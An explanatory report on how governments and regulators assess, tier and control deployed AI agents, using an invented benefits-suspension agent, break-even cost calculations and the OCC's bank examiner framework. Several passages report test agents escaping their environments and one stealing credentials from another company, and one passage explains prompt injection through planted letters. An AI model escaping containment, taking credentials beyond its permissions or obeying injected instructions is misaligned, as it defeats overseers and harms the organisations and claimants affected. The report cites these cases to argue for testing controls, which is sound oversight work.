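# Decision tools for government oversight of deployed AI agents and their risk tiers

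## What are deployed AI agents, and what must governments decide about them?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. It can send messages, change records or make payments, whereas a chatbot only returns answers. Governments run agents in public services and supervise banks, insurers and other firms that run them. In both roles, officials must decide whether an agent may operate, what it may access or change, and who monitors it. Oversight tools are the questionnaires, scoring methods, frameworks and software that help them make these decisions. Many sort agents into risk tiers and set duties for each tier.

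### From chatbot to agent

*Agentic AI* (2026), by staff at the CNIL, France's data protection authority, found no agreed definition of an agent. It cited about ten competing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's own definition is a reasonable starting point. According to the OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Autonomy here means how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps.

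Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. A chatbot answers a question and stops. In an agent, ordinary software gives the model a list of tools, such as "look up a claim" or "send a letter". The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to use it with. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the agent reaches its goal or a limit, or until somebody stops it.

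The software also keeps a record of earlier steps and feeds it back to the model, which gives the agent a memory. Later steps can then depend on what earlier ones found, and some systems also carry notes from one case to the next. If the agent misreads something early on, the error can carry into later steps and, in those systems, into later cases.

A permission is an action, tool or data source that an agent can technically use and that officials have approved. Technical access and official approval don't always match. For example, a rule may forbid an agent to change bank details while its login still lets it do so. The OECD's wording includes neither permissions nor memory, but permissions are probably the most useful control an official has, because staff can change them without changing the model.

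Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. In *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*, Kannan describes Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot run by India's agriculture ministry that answers more than 8,000 queries a day from farmers about government schemes. A wrong answer can mislead a farmer, but the farmer still has to do something before any money moves. Kannan argues that once such a system can open case files and act on them, officials must decide what it may do and who remains accountable, as well as check whether its answers are correct. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, makes a similar distinction for US agencies between an assistant that drafts an email and an agent that holds credentials and can change records.

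The related phrase "agentic AI" causes some confusion. The OECD reserves it for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and run for long periods with little supervision. Others, including Kannan, also use it for single agents. The number of agents matters to officials when one agent hands work to another, because it becomes harder to tell which agent had permission to do what.

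A deployed agent is one in real use with real permissions, unlike a model that a company is still developing or testing. That boundary does not always hold. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments in 2026, and Tsipursky recounts in FedScoop that at least one agent under test reached another company's systems. Still, most oversight decisions should be made for each deployment, because the same model can power a drafting assistant in one office and a payment system in another, and it would make little sense to give both the same rules.

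### What "Super Intelligence" means in US documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The full text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, so it would include both a simple fraud score and an agent.

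AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but the US executive branch uses the word differently. A federal agency that reports an "SI system" is therefore making no claim about how capable the system is, and the system may be quite modest.

The order changes no statute and places no duties on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It also doesn't require agencies to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants, so both terms remain in use. Giella found them mixed even in new material. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects from one of its offices had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor has ordered state agencies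 to keep the old term.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which could be wider or narrower than the present one. Only Congress can enact the new definition, but if it did, any federal oversight tool that uses the statutory definition to set its scope would cover a different set of systems.

### An invented example: the benefits agent

Suppose a welfare ministry runs an agent that reads benefit claims, requests documents, sends letters, updates case records and suspends payments. It takes 10,000 actions a day. This hypothetical agent is a useful example because its actions range from trivial to serious.

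For example, the agent reads a claim file, notices that a payslip is missing and writes to the claimant. Three weeks later it finds no reply, marks the claimant as uncooperative and suspends the payment. But the claimant did reply, on paper, and the letter is waiting in a scanning queue. Each step follows from the one before, and a person who reviewed only the last one would see a suspension with a plausible reason.

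Scale adds to the problem. If the agent took 10,000 actions a day and one in a thousand were wrong, it would make ten mistakes a day. Ten badly worded letters would be a nuisance, but ten wrongly suspended payments could leave households short of rent, and paying the money back a month later would not undo an eviction.

Live services already do parts of this work. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes how Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and how Ukraine's Diia.AI delivers income certificates that citizens request in a chat. Singapore has come closer to the invented case with an agent that guided applicants through a mock application for social assistance, though only in a sandbox, a closed test setting. All three help people get something they want, but the invented benefits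 agent is a harder case because it can also take something away.

### Government as user and as supervisor

A government that uses agents is responsible for what they do to the public in its name. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment, fraud detection, permit issuing and document processing among the workflows where governments might use agents. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* describes a government department that already uses an agent to sort incoming correspondence and determine which legal provisions apply to a query. The US federal portal America.gov started in September 2026 as a place to ask questions, but MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports plans to add transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment.

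So far, organisations that use agents seem to set fairly tight limits on what they can do alone. For the OECD, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Yuko Harayama and their colleagues spoke with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including some public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, where a person has to review or approve what comes next. The sample is small and the organisations described their own practices, so we can infer little about the typical ministry.

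Governments are also exchanging views through the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, which sits under the OECD's working party of senior digital government officials. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, the group says it aims to understand what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. The group's members expect real value from agents but write that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep agents safe.

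As a supervisor, a government oversees agents that belong to somebody else. A financial regulator does not choose a bank's agent, usually cannot see its logs without asking, and acts through whatever powers the law provides. It can still hold the bank responsible. According to a white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia, summarised in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, an agent is not a new legal entity and the organisation answers for its actions. The institute advises boards to treat deployment as a decision to delegate authority rather than as a technology purchase, advice that would suit a ministry equally well.

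The same five decisions come up in both roles, though they take different forms.

| Decision | Agency that runs its own agent | Authority that supervises a firm's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | Issue the login and permissions | Approve the use, or raise no objection |
| Allow with conditions | Let the agent propose suspensions, with a caseworker's approval before each one | Require staff approval above a payment limit, or regular reports |
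| Pause | Switch off some or all permissions while staff look into a problem | Ask or order the firm to stop the agent for a time |
| Withdraw | End the use and give the work back to staff | Revoke approval or prohibit the use |
| Inspect | Read logs, sample cases and test the controls | Demand records, question managers and examine the agent at work |

Where the law requires no prior approval, a supervisor "allows" an agent by doing nothing, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists. Pausing an agent takes preparation, because claims keep arriving after it stops and somebody has to handle them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, while fewer than a third have oversight frameworks and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent off. These survey figures are second-hand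 and rough. An agency without a shutdown procedure would have to improvise one during an incident.

Some agents don't fit neatly into either role. A citizen or a company may send its own agent to a government service, which must then decide whether to deal with it. At a November 2026 webinar that Biometric Update covered, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated national ID systems as strong at confirming who approved an action but only partly able to establish on whose behalf the agent acts. She rated the means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

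### Risk tiers and the tools that assign them

Officials generally assess risk by estimating how likely a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be. Inherent risk is the risk of using an agent without controls, and residual risk is what remains with controls in place. For the benefits agent, the inherent risk includes wrongly suspending benefits at machine speed. Requiring a caseworker to approve every suspension should lower the residual risk, provided the caseworker actually reads the files, but it doesn't change the risk from the agent's letters and record changes. An official who sees only the residual rating cannot tell how much it depends on the caseworker.

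A risk tier is a class of agents or uses that officials judge similar in risk and to which they apply the same duties. Readers who move between schemes can easily misread the numbering, since tier 1 is the most serious in some and the least serious in others.

Tsipursky's "authority ladder" in FedScoop is a simple example with three levels. At level one, AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person acts on them under ordinary privacy and review rules. Level-two agents may take reversible actions within tight limits, with short-lived credentials and full logs. Level three covers agents that can, among other things, alter important records, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial consequences. Before using such an agent, an agency should obtain an independent evaluation and test its incident response. The benefits agent would be at level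 three, even if most of its 10,000 daily actions were harmless. It might drop to level two if it could not suspend payments and staff checked its letters and important record changes. The ladder is one consultant's proposal and has no test data to support it, but it shows how a tier can depend more on permissions than on the model.

Any risk tier rests on estimates that may be poor. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, writing for the OECD, distinguish risk from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate likelihood or severity. They place many emerging AI risks under uncertainty because there is little historical evidence and behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict behaviour after deployment. This would apply to a newly deployed benefits agent, so its tier would be a judgement about what could go wrong, made without a record of how often it does.

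Oversight tools come in a few main kinds, and an authority may use several together. With a scored questionnaire, an official answers set questions about an agent and a formula turns the answers into a risk tier. An examiner framework is a guide that inspectors, such as bank examiners, follow when they review a firm. An inventory, such as those US federal agencies compile, lists the systems an organisation uses, with details such as purpose and owner. A permission policy sets out what an agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it may never do.

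Tsipursky's proposal includes an "authority statement", close to a permission policy, for every agent an agency buys. It would list the agent's credentials, the networks it can reach, the data it can read, how it can write to outsiders and each action it can take without human approval. For the benefits agent, the list would have to include suspending payments, a power that is not obvious from a product name such as "claims assistant".

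## What should an oversight tool tell the official who has to decide?

Suppose a tool places the benefits agent in the most serious of three risk tiers. The ministry could refuse the agent, let it propose suspensions for a caseworker to approve, take away its power to suspend payments, or run it as designed with closer monitoring. The official cannot choose among these options from the tier alone, because the tier doesn't include what each would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

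### Ratings and decisions

Deciding what to do about an agent, unlike rating its risk, commits somebody to a course of action and makes them answerable for it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for assessing agents, requires three things before an organisation deploys one: evidence that the agent and its controls work; permission under law, contract and policy; and an accountable person's acceptance of the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others, and a risk score does not automatically set how much independence the agent gets.

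Cuneo and colleagues give the fictional example of a bank that wants an assistant to explain bills and arrange payments. The bank's payment service already works, but nobody has tested the assistant with it. The bank therefore approves engineering and testing but not deployment. An official would find it hard to reach that decision from a rating of "high risk" or "medium risk". They have not tested whether their method improves real decisions, so its value for now lies in the reasoning.

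*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats evaluation results and measures of uncertainty as evidence for an authorisation, never as the authorisation itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps from testing to a decision. Assessors turn "what could go wrong?" into requirements with thresholds, then run repeated tests to obtain failure rates. Officials use the results to deploy or block the agent, change its autonomy, send cases to human review or reverse a change. Someone has to set the thresholds by judging the consequences of failure, since a 1% failure rate might be tolerable for reminder letters but unacceptable for suspensions.

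Even a good numerical ranking can fail to settle the choice. In a worked example, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* compares five ways to reduce coastal pollution. Investing in new technology has the highest estimated net value, £60 million, give or take £20 million, so a minister who saw only the net values would probably pick it. The preferred option is a larger clean-up team, worth £55 million, give or take £5 million, because the technology is riskier. New regulation is also estimated at £55 million, but it is ruled out because it might deter investment and low-income households would lose jobs.

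Tiers are still useful because an authority with hundreds of agents cannot weigh each one from scratch, and tiers quickly set minimum duties. US federal policy works roughly this way. Under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a "high-impact" classification triggers minimum practices, and a named person must still sign to accept the risk.

### What belongs in the report

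The table lists what that person would need before signing, with invented entries for the benefits agent.

| Required output | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Object of the assessment | Version 3 of the agent, for working-age claims, including its power to suspend payments |
| What it can reach and change | Reads claim files and bank details; changes case records; sends letters; suspends payments |
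| Who could suffer harm | Claimants, above all those who reply on paper or have rent due within days |
| Evidence behind each rating | Severity: high, from last year's appeals. Likelihood: medium, from staff judgement only |
| Available options | Refuse; require caseworker approval; remove the suspension power; allow as designed |
| Residual risk under each option | With caseworker approval: fewer wrongful suspensions, same number of wrong letters |
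| Uncertainty | Chance of a mass wrongful suspension: 0.5% to 2% a month |
| Events that require a new assessment | New model, new tool, wider group of claimants, or a jump in successful appeals |

Assessors can easily rate the wrong thing. A test of the underlying model leaves out the agent's tools, and a rating of the whole agent mixes a few suspensions with thousands of harmless letters. If the official is deciding whether to grant one permission, the assessment should cover that permission. A narrower scope can also make an otherwise infeasible assessment possible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose behaviour they cannot characterise, and that organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until an ordinary risk assessment can cover them. This makes the agent less useful, but the official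 knows what they are approving.

The tool should also show what supports each rating. The risk assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires evidence rather than assertion in every row, including who delegated each part of the agent's authority, and organisations must complete it again whenever that authority changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) would add the assumptions behind each risk entry, the entry's owner, what would invalidate it and what staff could do if the risk occurred. Several people use the same entry at different times. An executive accepts the risk from a summary, an operator may face it months later in a puzzling case, and an auditor may have to work out whether the accepted risk matched the system in use.

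Cuneo and colleagues label each required control as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last label is especially useful because readers can mistake an untested control for a working one. Cuneo and colleagues also separate the agent's account of an action from the authoritative record. If the benefits agent logs "payment restored", the assessor should check the payment system before counting the case as fixed.

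The official needs to see what goes into a residual risk rating as well as the rating itself, because the rating alone doesn't show how much depends on the caseworker. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) separates the likelihood of a threat, its impact, the controls in force and the exposure that remains after them.

OMB's memorandum contains an official list that overlaps with much of the table. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, its impact assessment must cover:

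- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes
- the quality of the data and the model's capability
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- the schedule and procedures for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

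The comparison with existing processes matters because human caseworkers also suspend payments wrongly. An assessment that counted every wrongful suspension by the agent as added harm would overstate the harm from deploying it. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding whether somebody stays eligible for benefits, so a federal version of the benefits agent would need an assessment.

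OMB also sensibly ties reassessment to a "significant modification", meaning a change to the system or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that agencies also hold reviews every three or six months and agree "if-then" triggers in advance, so that a certain pattern of incidents would automatically bring stricter controls or suspension. Xavier has not tested this framework either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that an old result may still apply after operating conditions change, but somebody has to check whether it does.

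### The authority statement

OMB's list has no entry for what a system can reach or change. For federal agents, the "authority statement" from Tsipursky's opinion piece in FedScoop would fill most of that gap. For the benefits agent, it might contain:

- **Credentials:** one account in the claims system, renewed daily
- **Network reach:** claims system, document store and letter service
- **Code execution:** none
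- **Data access:** claim files, payment history and bank details, read-only
- **External communication:** letters to claimants, without review
- **Actions without human approval:** request documents, update case records, suspend payments

Tsipursky wants contracting officers and chief information officers to approve any increase in authority as deliberately as they approve access to sensitive systems. The ministry would have to approve a changed statement before the vendor's next update could let the agent close claims. Legal practitioners writing on Mondaq give companies similar advice and also recommend recording the agent's goals, its prohibited actions and the events that send a case to a person. Without a list of prohibited actions, an official who finds "change bank details" missing from the statement cannot tell whether someone prohibited the action or forgot to list it.

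The statement can inform an assessment but cannot replace one. It leaves out how often the agent makes mistakes, who would suffer from them and how well the controls work. It also covers only the authority that people meant to grant. In July 2026, the escaped test agent that FedScoop describes stole credentials from the AI company Hugging Face during a campaign of roughly 17,600 actions. A list of the credentials issued to that agent would have left out the ones it stole. The official therefore needs evidence that the limits hold, such as a test of whether the agent can get past them. The independent evaluation at the top of Tsipursky's ladder could supply that evidence.

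### When a control is worth its cost

Once the official has a list of options, they can compare the cost of each control with the harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful event in a given month and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected loss is then *p × L* a month. If a control removes a share *e* of that loss and costs *c* a month, it is worth applying when

*e × p × L > c*

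*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, contains the same principle: preventing a risk should cost less than the risk would. It also helps define *L*, which should include impact costs, such as claimants' rent arrears, and correction costs, such as the staff time needed to restore payments.

Suppose a faulty update could make the benefits agent wrongly suspend hundreds of payments before anybody noticed, causing a loss of £500,000. Requiring caseworker approval would cost £4,000 a month and remove 60% of the expected harm. If *p* is the probability of such an incident in a given month, approval prevents £300,000 × *p* of expected harm a month, so it breaks even when *p* is £4,000 ÷ £300,000, or about 1.33%.

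| Monthly probability | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit of the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | £1,500 | −£2,500 |
| 1.33% | £4,000 | £0 |
| 2% | £6,000 | £2,000 |

If the assessors' best estimate is "0.5% to 2%", it doesn't settle whether to use the control. A tool that reported only the midpoint, 1.25%, would show a loss of £250 a month, which would seem to count against the control. If it rounded the midpoint to 1.5%, it would show a gain of £500. An official who saw only one of these results would have no way of knowing that neither should carry much weight.

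A tool should report a range for each estimate and show the value at which the decision would change. The UK government's *Green Book* recommends giving a central estimate with a range around it and requires "switching values", the values an assumption would have to reach for the preferred option to stop being worthwhile. In HM Treasury's example, a project with an expected initial cost of £2 million stays worthwhile until that cost reaches £2.582 million. An official can judge whether an overrun of that size is plausible without knowing the exact cost.

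The tool should also identify the missing fact that would settle the choice. For the benefits agent, the obvious candidate is *p*, but it is hard to learn from experience. A year without the event would hardly help the ministry distinguish a monthly probability of 2% from one of 0.5%, because the chance of such a year is 78% in the first case and 94% in the second.

Narrowing the estimate of the loss, *L*, looks more promising. With *p* between 0.5% and 2%, approval pays for itself across the whole range if *L* is above about £1.33 million, and nowhere in the range if *L* is below about £333,000. Staff might narrow *L* within weeks by checking how many payments the agent could suspend before an alarm sounded and what past suspensions had cost. They could also test *e* by planting known errors among the suspensions that caseworkers review. If approval removed less than 40% of the harm, it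 would not pay for itself even at a 2% risk, and the ministry should look for a better control.

Finding out the true figure also costs money. If 0.5% and 2% were equally likely, the control would lose £250 a month on average, so the ministry would not use it. If the ministry could learn the true figure first, it would apply the control only in the 2% case and gain £1,000 a month on average, so it should pay no more than that to find out.

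Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, build this approach into a procedure for changes to agents that are already running. The organisation declares the highest level of harm it will accept, works out from its records how high or low the harm could be after the change, and then either decides or names the evidence it still needs. In one experiment, they considered two controls that refused risky actions and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide on either control, because it did not show what the agent would do after a refusal. They then reran only the blocked runs from saved states, which led to the same decisions as live trials with half as many agent calls. The experiment took place in a closed computing environment, and a welfare ministry would find it harder to save and replay real cases. But the result suggests that collecting more ordinary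 logs may not help if they lack the facts needed for the decision.

When several controls are available, the official should compare the extra harm each one prevents with its extra cost. Suppose that taking away the agent's suspension power would prevent all of the harm for £9,000 a month. Compared with no control, it would break even at *p* = 1.8%. Compared with caseworker approval, it would prevent an extra £200,000 × *p* of harm for an extra £5,000 a month, so it would be the better choice only if *p* were above 2.5%, which is outside the estimated range.

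The simple rule also treats a pound of cost and a pound of expected harm as equal, which some public bodies reject. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects organisations to take a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE has no fixed formula, but its rules of thumb allow costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. Its guidance does not cover benefit payments, but if the ministry borrowed a factor of three, the break-even probability would fall to 0.44% and the ministry would apply the control across the whole estimated range. At a factor of two, the break-even probability would be 0.67% and the estimate would not settle the choice. The ministry should set the factor before anybody sees the results, or people may pick one that gives the answer they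 want.

### Harms that cannot be priced

Some people would reject the calculation altogether because claimants have legal rights, and a ministry cannot excuse an unlawful suspension by showing that lawful treatment would have cost more. *Pricing the Priceless* (Ackerman and Heinzerling, 2002) argues against cost-benefit analysis in environmental protection, where it requires putting prices on things such as human life and health. The same objection could be made to putting a price on a wrongful eviction.

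The rule ranks only the options that the law already allows. If the law requires a person to decide every suspension, the ministry must provide that person whether *p* is 2% or 0.02%, and the calculation can only help it choose among lawful ways of doing so. UK government guidance (2023) for accounting officers, the senior officials who answer to Parliament for public money, already treats a legal basis and value for money as separate requirements for a proposal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly puts rules before risk scores for single actions. A policy may forbid an agent to send personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval, whatever the risk score, and the score decides only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

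This reply is convincing where the law gives a clear yes or no, but weaker where legality depends on balancing people's rights against the system's purpose. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) reads the Act as requiring this balancing, and proposes that assessors consider the potential harm to fundamental rights before they quantify risk. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes that they use legal reasoning to balance the rights separately for each deployment scenario, and revise the conclusion if new facts emerge. In these cases, the official needs to see the legal reasoning for the particular use as well as the conclusion that it is lawful.

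Lawful options can also cause harm that nobody can sensibly price. The UK government's *Green Book* keeps such effects separate from the monetary total and warns against deciding on any single measure. It also suggests calculating how much the unpriced benefits would need to be worth to justify an option's cost. If *p* were 1%, caseworker approval would cost £4,000 a month and prevent £3,000 of priced harm. The official would have to judge whether the unpriced benefits, such as less fear among claimants and more trust in the service, were worth at least the remaining £1,000.

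The monetary total can also hide who bears the loss. Losing £100 hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so the Green Book allows analysts to weight losses by income. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. If claimants had half the national median income, each pound they lost would count as about £2.46. If they bore the entire £500,000 loss, the break-even probability would fall from 1.33% to 0.54%, close to the bottom of the estimated range. Analysts must show the weighted and unweighted figures together so that the official can see how much the weighting affects the case for the control.

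## Which features of an agent should set its risk tier?

How advanced an agent's technology is would be a poor guide to the harm it can do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, takes this view in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its examiners on 4 November. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Similarly, at the welfare ministry, a ten-line program that suspends any claim after 21 days without a reply could do far more damage than the most advanced language model on the market, if that model only drafted letters for caseworkers to check.

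The example is only an illustration, and it works only while an agent stays within its permissions, which the test agent that stole credentials in July 2026 did not do. A ten-line program will never search for another login, so capability still matters when officials judge whether an agent's limits will hold.

Officials can rarely measure the probability and size of a loss (*p* and *L* in the break-even rule) for a new agent, so they use observable features as substitutes, although each is misleading in some cases.

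### Severity, numbers and reversibility

Severity measures how much harm one failure would do to the person or organisation it hits. Severity alone doesn't capture the total harm from small errors that repeat. Suppose an agent underpaid 200,000 claimants by £2 a week. Each claimant would lose £104 a year, and together they would lose £20.8 million. An assessor who looked only at the loss to one claimant would rate the agent as low-risk.

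Setting tiers by the number of people affected would catch that case but miss others. An agent that arranges housing for twenty people in witness protection affects few people, yet one leaked address could get somebody killed. For a fast agent, the count should include everyone it could harm before anybody stopped it, which may be far more people than it harms on an ordinary day.

Reversibility is whether somebody can undo an action, how fast, and at what cost. It is not enough to rank risk on its own, because it would rate a reminder letter, which nobody can unsend, as more dangerous than a suspension of payments, which a caseworker can lift in a minute. Lifting the suspension corrects the ministry's record, but the claimant's situation can be much harder to restore. The time it takes to notice the error also matters, since a one-minute correction is little help to somebody who has gone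 without money for six weeks.

Staff can often change how reversible an action is. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for security managers, recommends making an action recoverable before giving an agent more independence. For instance, an agent might disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. The ministry could let its agent flag a payment for suspension three days ahead, and the payment would go out as normal unless a caseworker confirmed the suspension.

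### Permissions and autonomy

Permissions determine what an agent can reach and change. The number of permissions is a poor measure of risk, because an agent that can only suspend payments could do more harm than one that can read forty public registers. Assessors sometimes need to judge permissions in combination. For example, an agent that can both read incoming letters and change bank details is much more dangerous than an agent with only one of those permissions, because an outsider could plant instructions in a letter to make the agent change the details, an attack known as prompt injection.

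Two agents with identical permissions may also differ in how much they do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, separates this autonomy from "agency", which is close to what permissions allow. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools but keep asking its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. Setting a risk tier by autonomy alone would be misleading, because a fully autonomous agent may be able to do hardly anything.

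Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, with Level 1 the least autonomous. The examples in the table apply their levels to the benefits agent.

| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Benefits agent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A caseworker asks for a summary of a payslip |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent checks documents while the caseworker calculates entitlement |
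| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks how to treat irregular income, then continues |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off | The agent prepares a suspension and waits for approval |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene | The agent suspends the payment by itself |

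To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, changing only the user's role and keeping the same model, tools, working environment and request. The user wants a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and looks for literature on concepts that the user highlights. At level 4, the agent does nearly everything but stops when it needs a password or the user's agreement to the report's format. At level 5, it turns the original request into a finished report, including the data analysis.

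A ministry can therefore buy a very capable model and still make it stop before every suspension, or let a weak model run alone on a narrow task. If a vendor argues that its agent scores well enough on tests to work unsupervised, officials can accept the scores and still require supervision.

The levels describe how an agent is designed to work, which may differ from how an office uses it. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from the user to do something risky may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that does the same thing alone. A caseworker who approves 400 suspensions a day without opening the files adds little protection.

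They also propose "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a specific set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. That would suit officials, but the suggested test is less convincing. Assessors would first run the agent without help and class it as level 5 if it met a success threshold. If it failed, they would increase human involvement until it succeeded, and the amount needed would determine its level. An incompetent agent that runs unsupervised could then receive a lower autonomy level than a competent one, because it needed more help to pass. To set a risk tier, officials need to know how much supervision the agent will have in use.

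A single autonomy level for the whole agent is also often too coarse. The security checklist sets autonomy separately for five classes of action: reading, making changes that the agent can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending, and deleting. The benefits agent might read files without approval but wait for approval before each suspension, and an average of the two levels would not accurately describe either action.

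### Data, records and suppliers

Data sensitivity measures the harm that could follow if the agent exposed or misused the information it handles. A tier based on data sensitivity alone would understate the risk of an agent that controls a flood barrier using only public water levels. It could also overstate the risk of an agent that summarises medical records for the doctor who already holds them. If that agent cannot send anything elsewhere, it has few ways to misuse the records.

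Traceability is how well someone can later reconstruct what the agent did and why. Banks need some traceability for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's tiering method considers whether staff can trace an output to a reason good enough for duties such as adverse action notices, in which a lender tells an applicant why it refused credit. Good records help staff find the people harmed by a mistake sooner and put things right, but they do not make the first mistake less likely. Anyone can read the rule in the ten-line program that suspends claims after 21 days and see why it stopped a payment, but the program still stops payments to claimants whose replies are waiting to be scanned.

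Dependence on outside suppliers is the extent to which other organisations control the agent's behaviour. A supplier may change the model, withdraw the service or suffer a breach, and the agency may learn of it late. The agency may not even know who all its suppliers are. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, many vendors build their products on another company's AI, so a bank can rely on a firm with which it has no contract. Another article there, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, adds that a vendor may put new AI functions into an existing product without the bank realising how the risk has changed.

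An agent built in-house can still be riskier than one from a large vendor, because two employees who build it over a summer may test and document it less than the vendor would. Supplier risk is also easy to miss when each agent is rated separately. If thirty agencies use the same model for small tasks, each may reasonably rate its own agent as low risk, even though one faulty update could disrupt all thirty at once.

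### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The OCC's framework brings most of these features together. It covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It also fills a gap left in April 2026, when the OCC and two other federal regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the revised guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

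The OCC wants examiners to use the new document when they review AI in ordinary banking, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It does not want them to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent makes bad loans, for example, the bank should manage that as a credit risk. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow.

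Sixteen components sit under six "pillars", and two of them appear twice.

| Pillar | Components | What examiners may consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | What the agent may do |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if its output or action is wrong |
| Control | Human approval before an action (human in the loop) or monitoring with the power to step in (human on the loop); cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
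| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls (again) | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity (again) | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep critical services running |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

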